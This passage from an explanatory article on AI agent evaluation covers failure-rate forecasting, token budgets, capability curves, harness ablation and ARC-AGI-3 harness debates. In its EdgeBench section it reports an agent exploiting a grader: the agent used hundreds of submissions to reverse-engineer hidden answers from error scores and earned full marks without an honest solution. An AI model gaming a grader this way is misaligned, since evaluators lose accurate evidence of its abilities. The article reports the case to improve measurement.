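| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate is about 1.5 times the lowest for CodeContests and more than 2,600 times the lowest for the larger model on MATH. With 64 attempts, the ranges are narrow, but only because the calculation assumes unlimited tasks. A real benchmark of 100 or 150 tasks gives only rough estimates of the moments.

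Singh and Singh also give a cautious range for the failure rate after more attempts, which accounts for the limited number of tasks. It uses only the share of tasks with no success in n attempts. The failure rate after more attempts can't be higher than that share, and it is lowest if all the tasks are equally hard. For a benchmark like the one in the first row of the table, with 16 attempts per task, the range typically runs from almost zero to 42%.

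They tested the Beta-Binomial forecast on the same data, using 64 attempts per task. To avoid treating tasks without a success as impossible, they added half a success and one attempt to each task's counts before estimating p. For MATH and CodeContests, the forecast failure rate was 4.5% to 29% above the top of the 95% interval calculated from the full data. For GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001%, below the interval of 0.09% to 0.38%. Nearly all the remaining failure on GSM8K comes from one task with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, and a smooth Beta curve misses a single hard task among many easy ones. Kazdan and colleagues found that the Beta-Binomial method can still be the best forecaster available, but its accuracy depends on how well the tasks fit its assumption that success rates follow a Beta distribution.

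### What an observed zero supports

Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests tasks in 10,000 attempts. For any one of these tasks, chosen in advance, the upper bound on p, the chance of success per attempt, is 0.03%, so it is reasonable to expect failure in the next ten attempts but not in the next 100,000. Singh and Singh compare two ways of handling tasks with no recorded successes. If p is exactly zero for all 87, 71.3% of the benchmark is still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If p is one in 20,000, the value given by their half-success estimate, 67.8% is still unsolved. After 100,000 attempts, all 87 tasks would remain unsolved under the first assumption, and about one would under the second.

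The zeros may not all reflect the model's programming ability. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. In 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions. A grader this strict can make p very small without making it zero.

After 64 independent failures in the warehouse, p is probably below 4.6% for this model, harness, grader and length of attempt. The failures don't show what would happen if each attempt could be longer. Even a forecast for another 64 attempts of the same length depends on how likely each value of p was before the first attempt. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the chance that the next 64 attempts all fail is about 50%. If small values were more common, as in Levi's fits, it is about 80%. If half of all such warehouses are impossible and p is spread evenly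 from 0 to 1 across the rest, it is 99%.

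## Longer attempts and the capability curve

More attempts won't help the warehouse agent if each one is too short. The shortest solution needs about 230,000 tokens, so every attempt with a limit of 200,000 will fail. The evaluator has to raise the limit to find out whether it is the problem.

### One long attempt or many short ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied longer attempts in 2026. Its paper *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial compute, which makes one attempt longer, from parallel compute, which adds more attempts.

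In the warehouse, 64 attempts of 200,000 tokens use 12.8 million tokens. The same total would allow 51 attempts of 250,000 tokens, each long enough for the full solution. Longer attempts help when the agent was making progress but ran out of tokens, and they give it time to notice and undo mistakes. They don't help once it has pushed a crate into a corner. A fresh attempt helps there, and also when success depends on an opening that the agent rarely finds. If the agent misunderstands the goal in the same way every time, neither longer nor fresh attempts help.

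Whether one long attempt is better than many short ones also depends on how success is spread across tasks. AISI's earlier post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is also enough for 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 independent attempts would solve about 72% of them. But if it always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%, compared with 30% for the single long attempt.

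*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's technical paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), made this comparison on real benchmarks, setting one attempt against ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, six models averaged 60.6% with ten attempts and 41.7% with one. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, they averaged 78.4% with ten and 50.1% with one. On two software benchmarks and FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, ten attempts were ahead by only 3 to 6 points, and only once the total budget reached several million tokens. With smaller budgets, each of the ten attempts was too short to make much progress.

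The comparison is slightly biased against long attempts because the harness ended an attempt when the agent gave equivalent answers three times in a row, so many long attempts stopped with tokens left over. The three newest models still did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, but that result is based on only 12 problems.

A long attempt is a better use of tokens than several short ones only if the agent builds on its earlier work. *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of 134 day-long tasks, tested this on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 hours without a break or in six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the restarts averaged 36.1. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents given 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems improved quickly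 at first, then fell behind independent sampling.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tests whether the early part of a run was useful. It cuts off a model's reasoning after t tokens, lets the model continue from there several times with 1,024 more tokens, and compares the results with fresh attempts that get t + 1,024 tokens. If the fresh attempts succeed just as often, the earlier reasoning helped no more than giving the same t tokens to a fresh attempt.

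### Sweeping the budget

A *capability curve* plots an agent's success rate against its budget. An evaluator doesn't need new attempts for every point on it. They can give each attempt the largest budget they can afford, record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, and then work out what a smaller budget would have shown:

success rate at budget B = share of attempts that succeeded within B tokens

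Suppose four warehouse attempts have up to 500,000 tokens each. Three succeed, after 240,000, 290,000 and 420,000 tokens, and the fourth fails. The curve is at 0% for a budget of 200,000 tokens, 25% for 250,000, 50% for 300,000 and 75% for 500,000.

This shortcut assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with a lower token limit. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, points out that someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who has a day. An agent that knows it has 10 million tokens may use the first million to explore, so cutting off its record at one million could understate what it would achieve if it had that limit from the start.

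The shortcut can also give too much credit. McFadyen and colleagues credited an attempt if any submitted answer was correct, even one the agent later replaced. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### Attempts that the budget cuts off

When an attempt hits its limit, the evaluator knows that it hadn't succeeded yet, but not whether it would have if it had continued. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore classifies a language model's answers as correct, incorrect, or cut off by the token limit, while most benchmarks combine the last two.

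Suppose 20 warehouse attempts have token limits set in advance, 250,000 for ten of them and 500,000 for the other ten. By 250,000 tokens, four of the 20 have succeeded, four have ended because the agent got a crate stuck and gave up, and 12 are still running. Six of those 12 have the lower limit and stop there. The other six continue, and three of them succeed before 500,000 tokens.

Counting every cut-off attempt as a failure gives a success rate of 7 in 20, or 35%. But the six attempts that stopped at 250,000 tokens would probably have done about as well as the six that continued. A better estimate for a budget of 500,000 tokens is therefore

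4/20 + 12/20 × 3/6 = 50%

This method works only if the limit doesn't depend on how an attempt is going. If the evaluator stops attempts that look hopeless and treats them as censored, the estimate will be too high. The method also can't estimate success beyond the largest limit in the data.

A dollar limit cuts off some models more often than others. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts hit the cost limit because its tokens were expensive. The model did poorly with small budgets but could get the best results with a large one.

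The most direct check is to let the cut-off attempts continue. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) did this in a test of whether agents can turn their own abilities into cheap tools. Many agents had used up their 5 million tokens. Some improved substantially when allowed to continue, but most of the gap between the tools and the underlying models remained, so the token limit explained only part of the poor results.

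### Reading the slope

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. A flat curve is evidence about this model in this harness, with this kind of feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues decide whether a curve is flat by comparing the score at the largest budget with the score at half that budget, then converting the difference into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a rise from 40% at 5 million tokens to 43% at 10 million is a slope of about 10 points. They call remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1 point.

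They tested the six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The table compares the average score at the largest budget with the score at the budget evaluators usually allow (the top of the range, where this varies). The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
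|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last three gains all look small, but for different reasons. On Terminal-Bench, the budget grew by only about a third, and the curve was still rising for all six models. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold and the scores barely changed.

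AISI's summary of the study reports much larger gains for software, about 25% across Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, because it measures them from 1 million to 10 million tokens. It reports gains of about 22% for maths and academic tasks. An evaluation that stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed these gains, but the existing software evaluations with the largest token budgets had already captured most of the software gains.

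### Security tasks that need tens of millions of tokens

AISI found the clearest gains on its own cybersecurity tasks. The narrow tasks require an agent to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a small system or decoding a message. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. An attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

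"The Last Ones" is a much longer task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also counted the steps each model completed, and two of the five models stopped making progress before the 100-million-token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably stopped because it got stuck early, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

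Extra spending doesn't help on every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored finished attempts as if they had been run on lower budgets. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, where agents attack systems, but on a benchmark of defensive work, more expensive attempts were not reliably better.

Newer models generally gain more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its attempts, *reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how few tokens it needs to solve them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more reliable on five, and were more efficient on four.

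Newer models don't improve on every task in these averages. AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, and refers to a forthcoming paper for the details. Chance may account for part of this. If two models each succeed half the time and get five attempts at a task, the newer one will have fewer successes 38% of the time. But a task that only the older model solves every time would be worth inspecting closely, since the newer model's failure can't mean that the task is beyond language models in general.

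### Tokens, human time and time horizons

AISI also compared the tokens that agents need with the time that skilled people take. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it took the cheapest success by any agent and fitted a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b

The exponent b was between about 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs five times as many. AISI's rough estimates are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Those figures rise too fast for an exponent of 0.7, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

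The fit leaves out tasks that no agent solved. If some long tasks are missing because they needed more tokens than anyone allowed, the long tasks that remain will be ones that needed unusually few, and the true exponent may be higher. Human time is also only a rough guide to how many tokens a single task needs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that 11% of coding tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

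If long tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget cuts them off first. This affects the *time horizon*, a popular measure of what an agent can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models on AISI's narrow security tasks, the estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

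The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens for 20 hours of human work, or 1.5 million per hour. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cover about 1.7 hours of human work, close to the 2-hour horizon. The lower estimate may therefore reflect the token budget more than the models' ability. A budget of 50 million tokens would cover 33 hours, well above the 14-hour horizon, so something other than tokens probably limits the models there. This is a rough calculation from one task.

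A time horizon doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during an attempt. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task, and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. The risk within each task is constant, but the overall risk seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second and 11% in the third, because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

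*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that repeated attempts can help separate the two effects. In this example, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task is 41%, the same as the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk rose during a task, two successes at the shorter task would be more likely than one at the longer. Zhao found that pattern for five leading models in METR's data, which suggests that agents become more likely to fail as they go on. But the result depends on several assumptions that the data can't test, and in a later version of the data it depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The pattern could also arise because human time is a poor measure of how hard the tasks are. Running agents on the same task at several lengths would help settle this.

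### A formula for the average curve

*EdgeBench* measured progress in hours instead of tokens. Its tasks include repairing software, proving theorems and playing games, and take experts 57 hours on average. Five models each worked on every task for 12 hours, three times over, and could submit work for scoring along the way. Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's best score so far followed this formula closely:

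S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, tmid is the time at which the curve reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how sharply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8 after one hour, the formula gives 55 / (1 + 0.8^0.93), or about 30. The table gives the fitted values and resulting scores for two of the models.

| Model | Ceiling | tmid | β | Score at 1 hour | Score at 12 hours |
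|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 0.8 hours | 0.93 | 30 | 51 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 4.8 hours | 0.44 | 21 | 38 |

The actual scores at 12 hours were 51.3 and 37.4, so the formula describes the measured period well. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it also predicted the scores up to 12 hours to within about one point.

The ceilings are much less certain. GLM-5.1 has the higher ceiling even though it trailed throughout the 12 hours. It had reached only 60% of its ceiling by the end, while Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 93%. According to the formula, GLM-5.1 would take the lead after about 360 hours, 30 times as long as these runs and five times as long as the longest runs in the study. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted the data almost as well, and they could level off at different heights. *EdgeBench* notes that the fitted ceiling is not necessarily an absolute limit.

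The formula also doesn't describe any single environment. On individual tasks, scores often stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or rose early and stopped. The average is smooth because the jumps came at different times. A ceiling of 55 could mean that the agent eventually gets 55 points on every task, or that it gets full marks on 55% of them and nothing on the rest. If an agent has scored zero on one task for 12 hours, we can't predict from the average curve whether it would score in the thirteenth.

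A rising curve can also be misleading, because a long attempt gives an agent more chances to exploit the grader. *EdgeBench* reports that, during the benchmark's development, an agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers to a physics problem from its error scores. The agent got full marks, while the best honest solution scored 0.165 out of 1. Tasks found to have such problems were revised or removed.

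### How large a budget is large enough

AISI is working on what it calls *minimum informative budgets*, which are found by raising the token budget until more tokens no longer improve a model's results. A failure below that budget may only mean that the agent needed more tokens, while a failure above it is better evidence about the model. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests using the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes instead. This figure should fall as the budget grows, then rise once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. The budget where it is lowest is economical, but the hardest tasks may need a larger one.

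A minimum informative budget would have to be set for each model and updated regularly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the largest useful token budget grows as new models come out.

Reach can also stop growing for reasons that have little to do with skill. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and HealthBench offers no such check. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit new answers and told some agents whether each answer was right. The extra answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Some of the difference may come from guessing, since an agent with feedback can keep trying until an answer is right.

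Agents also often got stuck giving equivalent answers, even after the harness marked them wrong, until it ended the attempt. This accounted for about 99% of failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and 92% on Humanity's Last Exam, so very few of those failures came from running out of tokens. The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro therefore doesn't show what the agents would have achieved if they had kept trying new ideas. A plateau can also appear when the harness drops or badly summarises earlier steps and the agent keeps losing track of what it has done.

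The measure of reach also usually misses tasks that a model solves only rarely. If a task counts only when the model succeeds in at least two of five attempts, a task that it solves 5% of the time will count only about 2% of the time. More attempts at each budget would help but cost more. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that saves money by ending repeated runs once an estimate is precise or stable enough, but the tool requires extra data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

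Late breakthroughs are harder to deal with. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who compared completion rates at 10 million and 20 million would have seen no change and might have concluded that the budget was large enough. The number of completed steps could have shown that some models were still making progress, but an environment that grades only the final result doesn't measure this.

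## Changing the harness: memory, context and tools

A bigger token budget helps little if the harness keeps deleting what the agent has learned. To find out whether the harness is causing a failure, researchers keep the model, environment and grader the same, change one part of the harness, and see which failures disappear. This method is called *harness ablation*. Researchers usually change what the model sees, what it remembers or which tools it can use.

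### Running an ablation

It is safer to start with every support switched on than to add supports one at a time to the harness that failed, because adding them singly misses supports that only work together. If the agent succeeds with all of them, the evaluator removes one at a time, leaving the others on. The warehouse agent fails again when it loses either the wider view or the higher token limit, so it needs both. With five supports, this method takes six versions of the harness, while testing every combination takes 32.

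The evaluator also has to rerun the original harness, because some failures disappear by luck. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of success in each of 20 environments and has failed its first 64 attempts in all of them. In another 64 attempts with the same harness, it will succeed at least once in nine or ten of the 20 on average, so a new harness that made no difference would appear to have fixed those failures.

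If a failure really disappears when the harness changes, the model could already do what the environment requires, provided the new harness doesn't contain hints about the answer. If the failure remains, an untried change to the memory, context or tools might still help.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores agents

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games without instructions, rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Both models and harnesses changed during that period, so the benchmark is a good case for separating their effects.

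The score is not the share of games solved. *ARC-AGI-3* rates each completed level by how many actions the agent needed compared with people:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among people who completed that level the first time they played. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

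The table shows what some imaginary agents would score if every game had six levels.

| What the agent does in every game | Levels completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Completes all levels with twice the human actions | 100% | 25% |
| Completes all levels with five times the human actions | 100% | 4% |
| Completes only level 1, with as many actions as people | 17% | 4.8% |
| Completes only level 1, with five times the human actions | 17% | 0.2% |

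An agent that finished a fifth of the games using five times as many actions as a human would score 0.8%, but an agent that finished none could get the same score. A score under 1% therefore shows that an agent played badly, but not how many games it finished.

The ARC Prize Foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median on a level. The paper says this barely affects scores, because finishing a level that slowly would earn less than 4% for it. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that is slow to understand level 2 never reaches levels 3 to 6, where it might have been quick. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, each official score comes from a single run, so small differences may be luck.

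### Launch scores and an early special harness

In the April version of the paper, the launch scores are 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. Figures published at launch differ slightly, and Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*, for example, gives Claude 0.25%. An agent that completed only the first level of one game in ten, as efficiently as people do, would score about 0.5%.

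The official harness gave models no tools. A short prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

A team at Duke University built a richer harness, in which the model could write Python code to search its record of past moves and screens. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, bp35. The tr87 result shows that the model could read the grid and work out at least one game it had seemed unable to play. Its failure on bp35, which at least two people had finished the first time they saw it, had some other cause that the harness didn't fix.

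The paper concludes that specially built harnesses don't carry over to new games, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers built their harnesses around three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and had no access to the full public set, so tr87 was apparently new to them too. If so, the Duke harness carried over to one new game and not to another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* calls tr87 a known environment, which would fit the paper's conclusion better.

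### What went wrong in 160 replays

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote down a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays. People then checked the findings, which fell into three failure modes.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 it had seen another action pour paint. It never combined the two into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target picture.

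Models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout. In other runs, models mistook the game for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept its theory and never recovered.

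Opus 4.7 failed by settling quickly on a theory, often a false one, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories but didn't commit to any. In ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then also considered theories based on Pong and Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the foundation analysed a separate run that asked for more explanation, in which the model may have played differently.

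These look like failures of reasoning, and ARC Prize treats them as such, but a model that can't remember why it made its earlier moves would also keep reconsidering questions it had already settled. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from the replays alone.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set, the 55 games used for official scores, and 13.3% on the 25 public games. OpenAI looked at the model's attempts and found that the harness was deleting two things.

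The harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it generates before its reply, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens.

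OpenAI then turned on two general settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. *Compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long, whereas the official harness cuts off the beginning. With both settings on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time reasoning before each action and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

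OpenAI reports a score only for the two settings together, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. Still, the result shows that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent failure to learn came from the harness. The same is probably true of some of the earlier replays, though nobody reran those models with the new settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with an official score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI used the public set, so the two scores come from different games. The foundation has been inconsistent about which set is harder, naming the private games in its paper and the public ones in its later testing policy.

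### Better models in the standard harness

Extra memory and tools don't help much if a model can't use them well. In May 2026, ARC Prize tested the OpenClaw harness, with memory and code execution, on the public games, and it scored 5.2%, according to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, scored 30.2% in July without a special harness. The previous Opus model, 4.8, had scored 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts the total number of public games beaten by any model at six of 25.

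The standard harness has also changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, around the release of Opus 4.8, the foundation rewrote the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. Comparisons with the launch scores therefore include a small harness change. That change can't explain the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 if both models ran with the new prompt.

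It is less clear what kind of improvement the jump represents. Opus 5 was the first Opus model Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public, so its training may have included similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, found a much smaller gain there. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

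Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the unusual game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. The evidence fits both better general reasoning and practice at this type of game contributing to the gains. We would need more results from unfamiliar games to tell how much each contributed.

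### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The *Provider Adapter* used OpenAI's context management, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the semi-private scores for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

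| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, got the most attention, but those runs used different reasoning efforts. Comparing scores within a row shows the harness's effect more clearly, because only the harness changes. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning switched off, the model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

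The better harness was also cheaper. At maximum effort, the run cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it. Across the combinations of game and reasoning effort that the model solved in both harnesses, runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

Oddly, the model did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This could be luck, since each score is from one run. Or a model without private reasoning may think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons a little in private may write down less. The harness discards the private reasoning.

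The table also gives limited evidence about the separate effects of the two settings that OpenAI tested only together. With reasoning switched off, there was presumably no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. Compaction or some other part of the adapter must have helped a lot in that row.

ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. For tu93, a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested could not run code.

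### One minimal harness, or models as deployed

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it tests every model under the same conditions. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to write down. The foundation thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should manage this without help. It also wants to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever built the harness. To show how much a special harness can raise scores, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

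OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way people use it. The company trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex both retain that reasoning. A harness that deletes earlier reasoning therefore tests a setup that OpenAI's products don't use.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this in a reply quoted by The Decoder. He still rules out harnesses made for the benchmark, but allows general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly. The foundation now reports results from both harnesses.

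The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position. Human testers had no notepad, but they remembered what they had just been thinking, so a model whose reasoning disappears after each move is at a disadvantage. The Provider Adapter is therefore the better test of whether a game is beyond a model's reasoning.

The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model can keep itself informed through short notes. But the same conditions can affect models very differently, as the foundation's results of 4 December 2026 show. The table's standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

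| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but the model's lower score in the standard harness implies that it was the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon trails Claude Fable 5.2 by more than 30 points in the standard harness but almost matches it with the adapter, so most of Gemini's failures in the standard harness can't come from an inability to work out the games.

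### What the harness explains and what newer models explain

News reports often compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. A table showing both models with each harness separates the two effects. All scores are at maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
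| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Switching to the newer model added more points than changing the harness. The newer model added about 55 points in the standard harness and about 60 with the two settings on, though the second comparison mixes public and semi-private games. Changing the harness added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because the stronger model's earlier reasoning was more useful to keep.

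GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set, which means it completed every level of all 55 games. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so failing only the last level of one six-level game would lower an agent's overall score by about 0.5 points. Less than six months earlier, the best models had scored under 1%.

Failures on the public games had different causes. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol finished a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level. Opus 5 beat five other public games without a special harness, so the newer model probably made the difference there. Even so, according to TNW, Opus 5 got much further in a harness built by Nvidia, where it cleared every level.

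## Partial help, transcripts and training

An agent that still fails with a good harness and a generous budget may lack a skill. But even a simple warehouse environment requires several skills, such as working out the goal, learning the rules and planning around obstacles. To find the missing one, a researcher can do part of the work for the agent and see whether it can do the rest.

### Helping a little more each time

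Suppose the warehouse instructions explain neither the goal nor the rules, and the agent has failed all 64 attempts. A researcher adds a hint and runs another 64 attempts, then repeats this with hints that give away more and more. The results in this table are invented.

| Help given | Successes in 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| An irrelevant message | 0 |
| The goal (every crate on a marked square) | 0 |
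| The goal and the rules | 1 |
| The goal, the rules and the fact that the crate by the door must move aside first | 30 |
| All of that and the first 60 moves | 41 |

The largest improvement comes from the hint about the crate by the door. With that hint, the agent plans and carries out the rest about half the time, so its main problem was probably not noticing that the crate was in the way. Its single success when it was given the goal and the rules could easily be luck, since 64 failures don't rule out a success probability of a few percent.

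Results are harder to interpret when the researcher gives the agent the opening moves, because this also shortens the task. At 1,000 tokens a move, supplying 60 moves saves the agent 60,000 tokens. The agent may also be able to finish by luck. If a level takes seven correct moves in a row, with four options each time, and the researcher supplies the first five, random play succeeds once in 16 tries on average. Running a random player from the same position shows how much luck could contribute.

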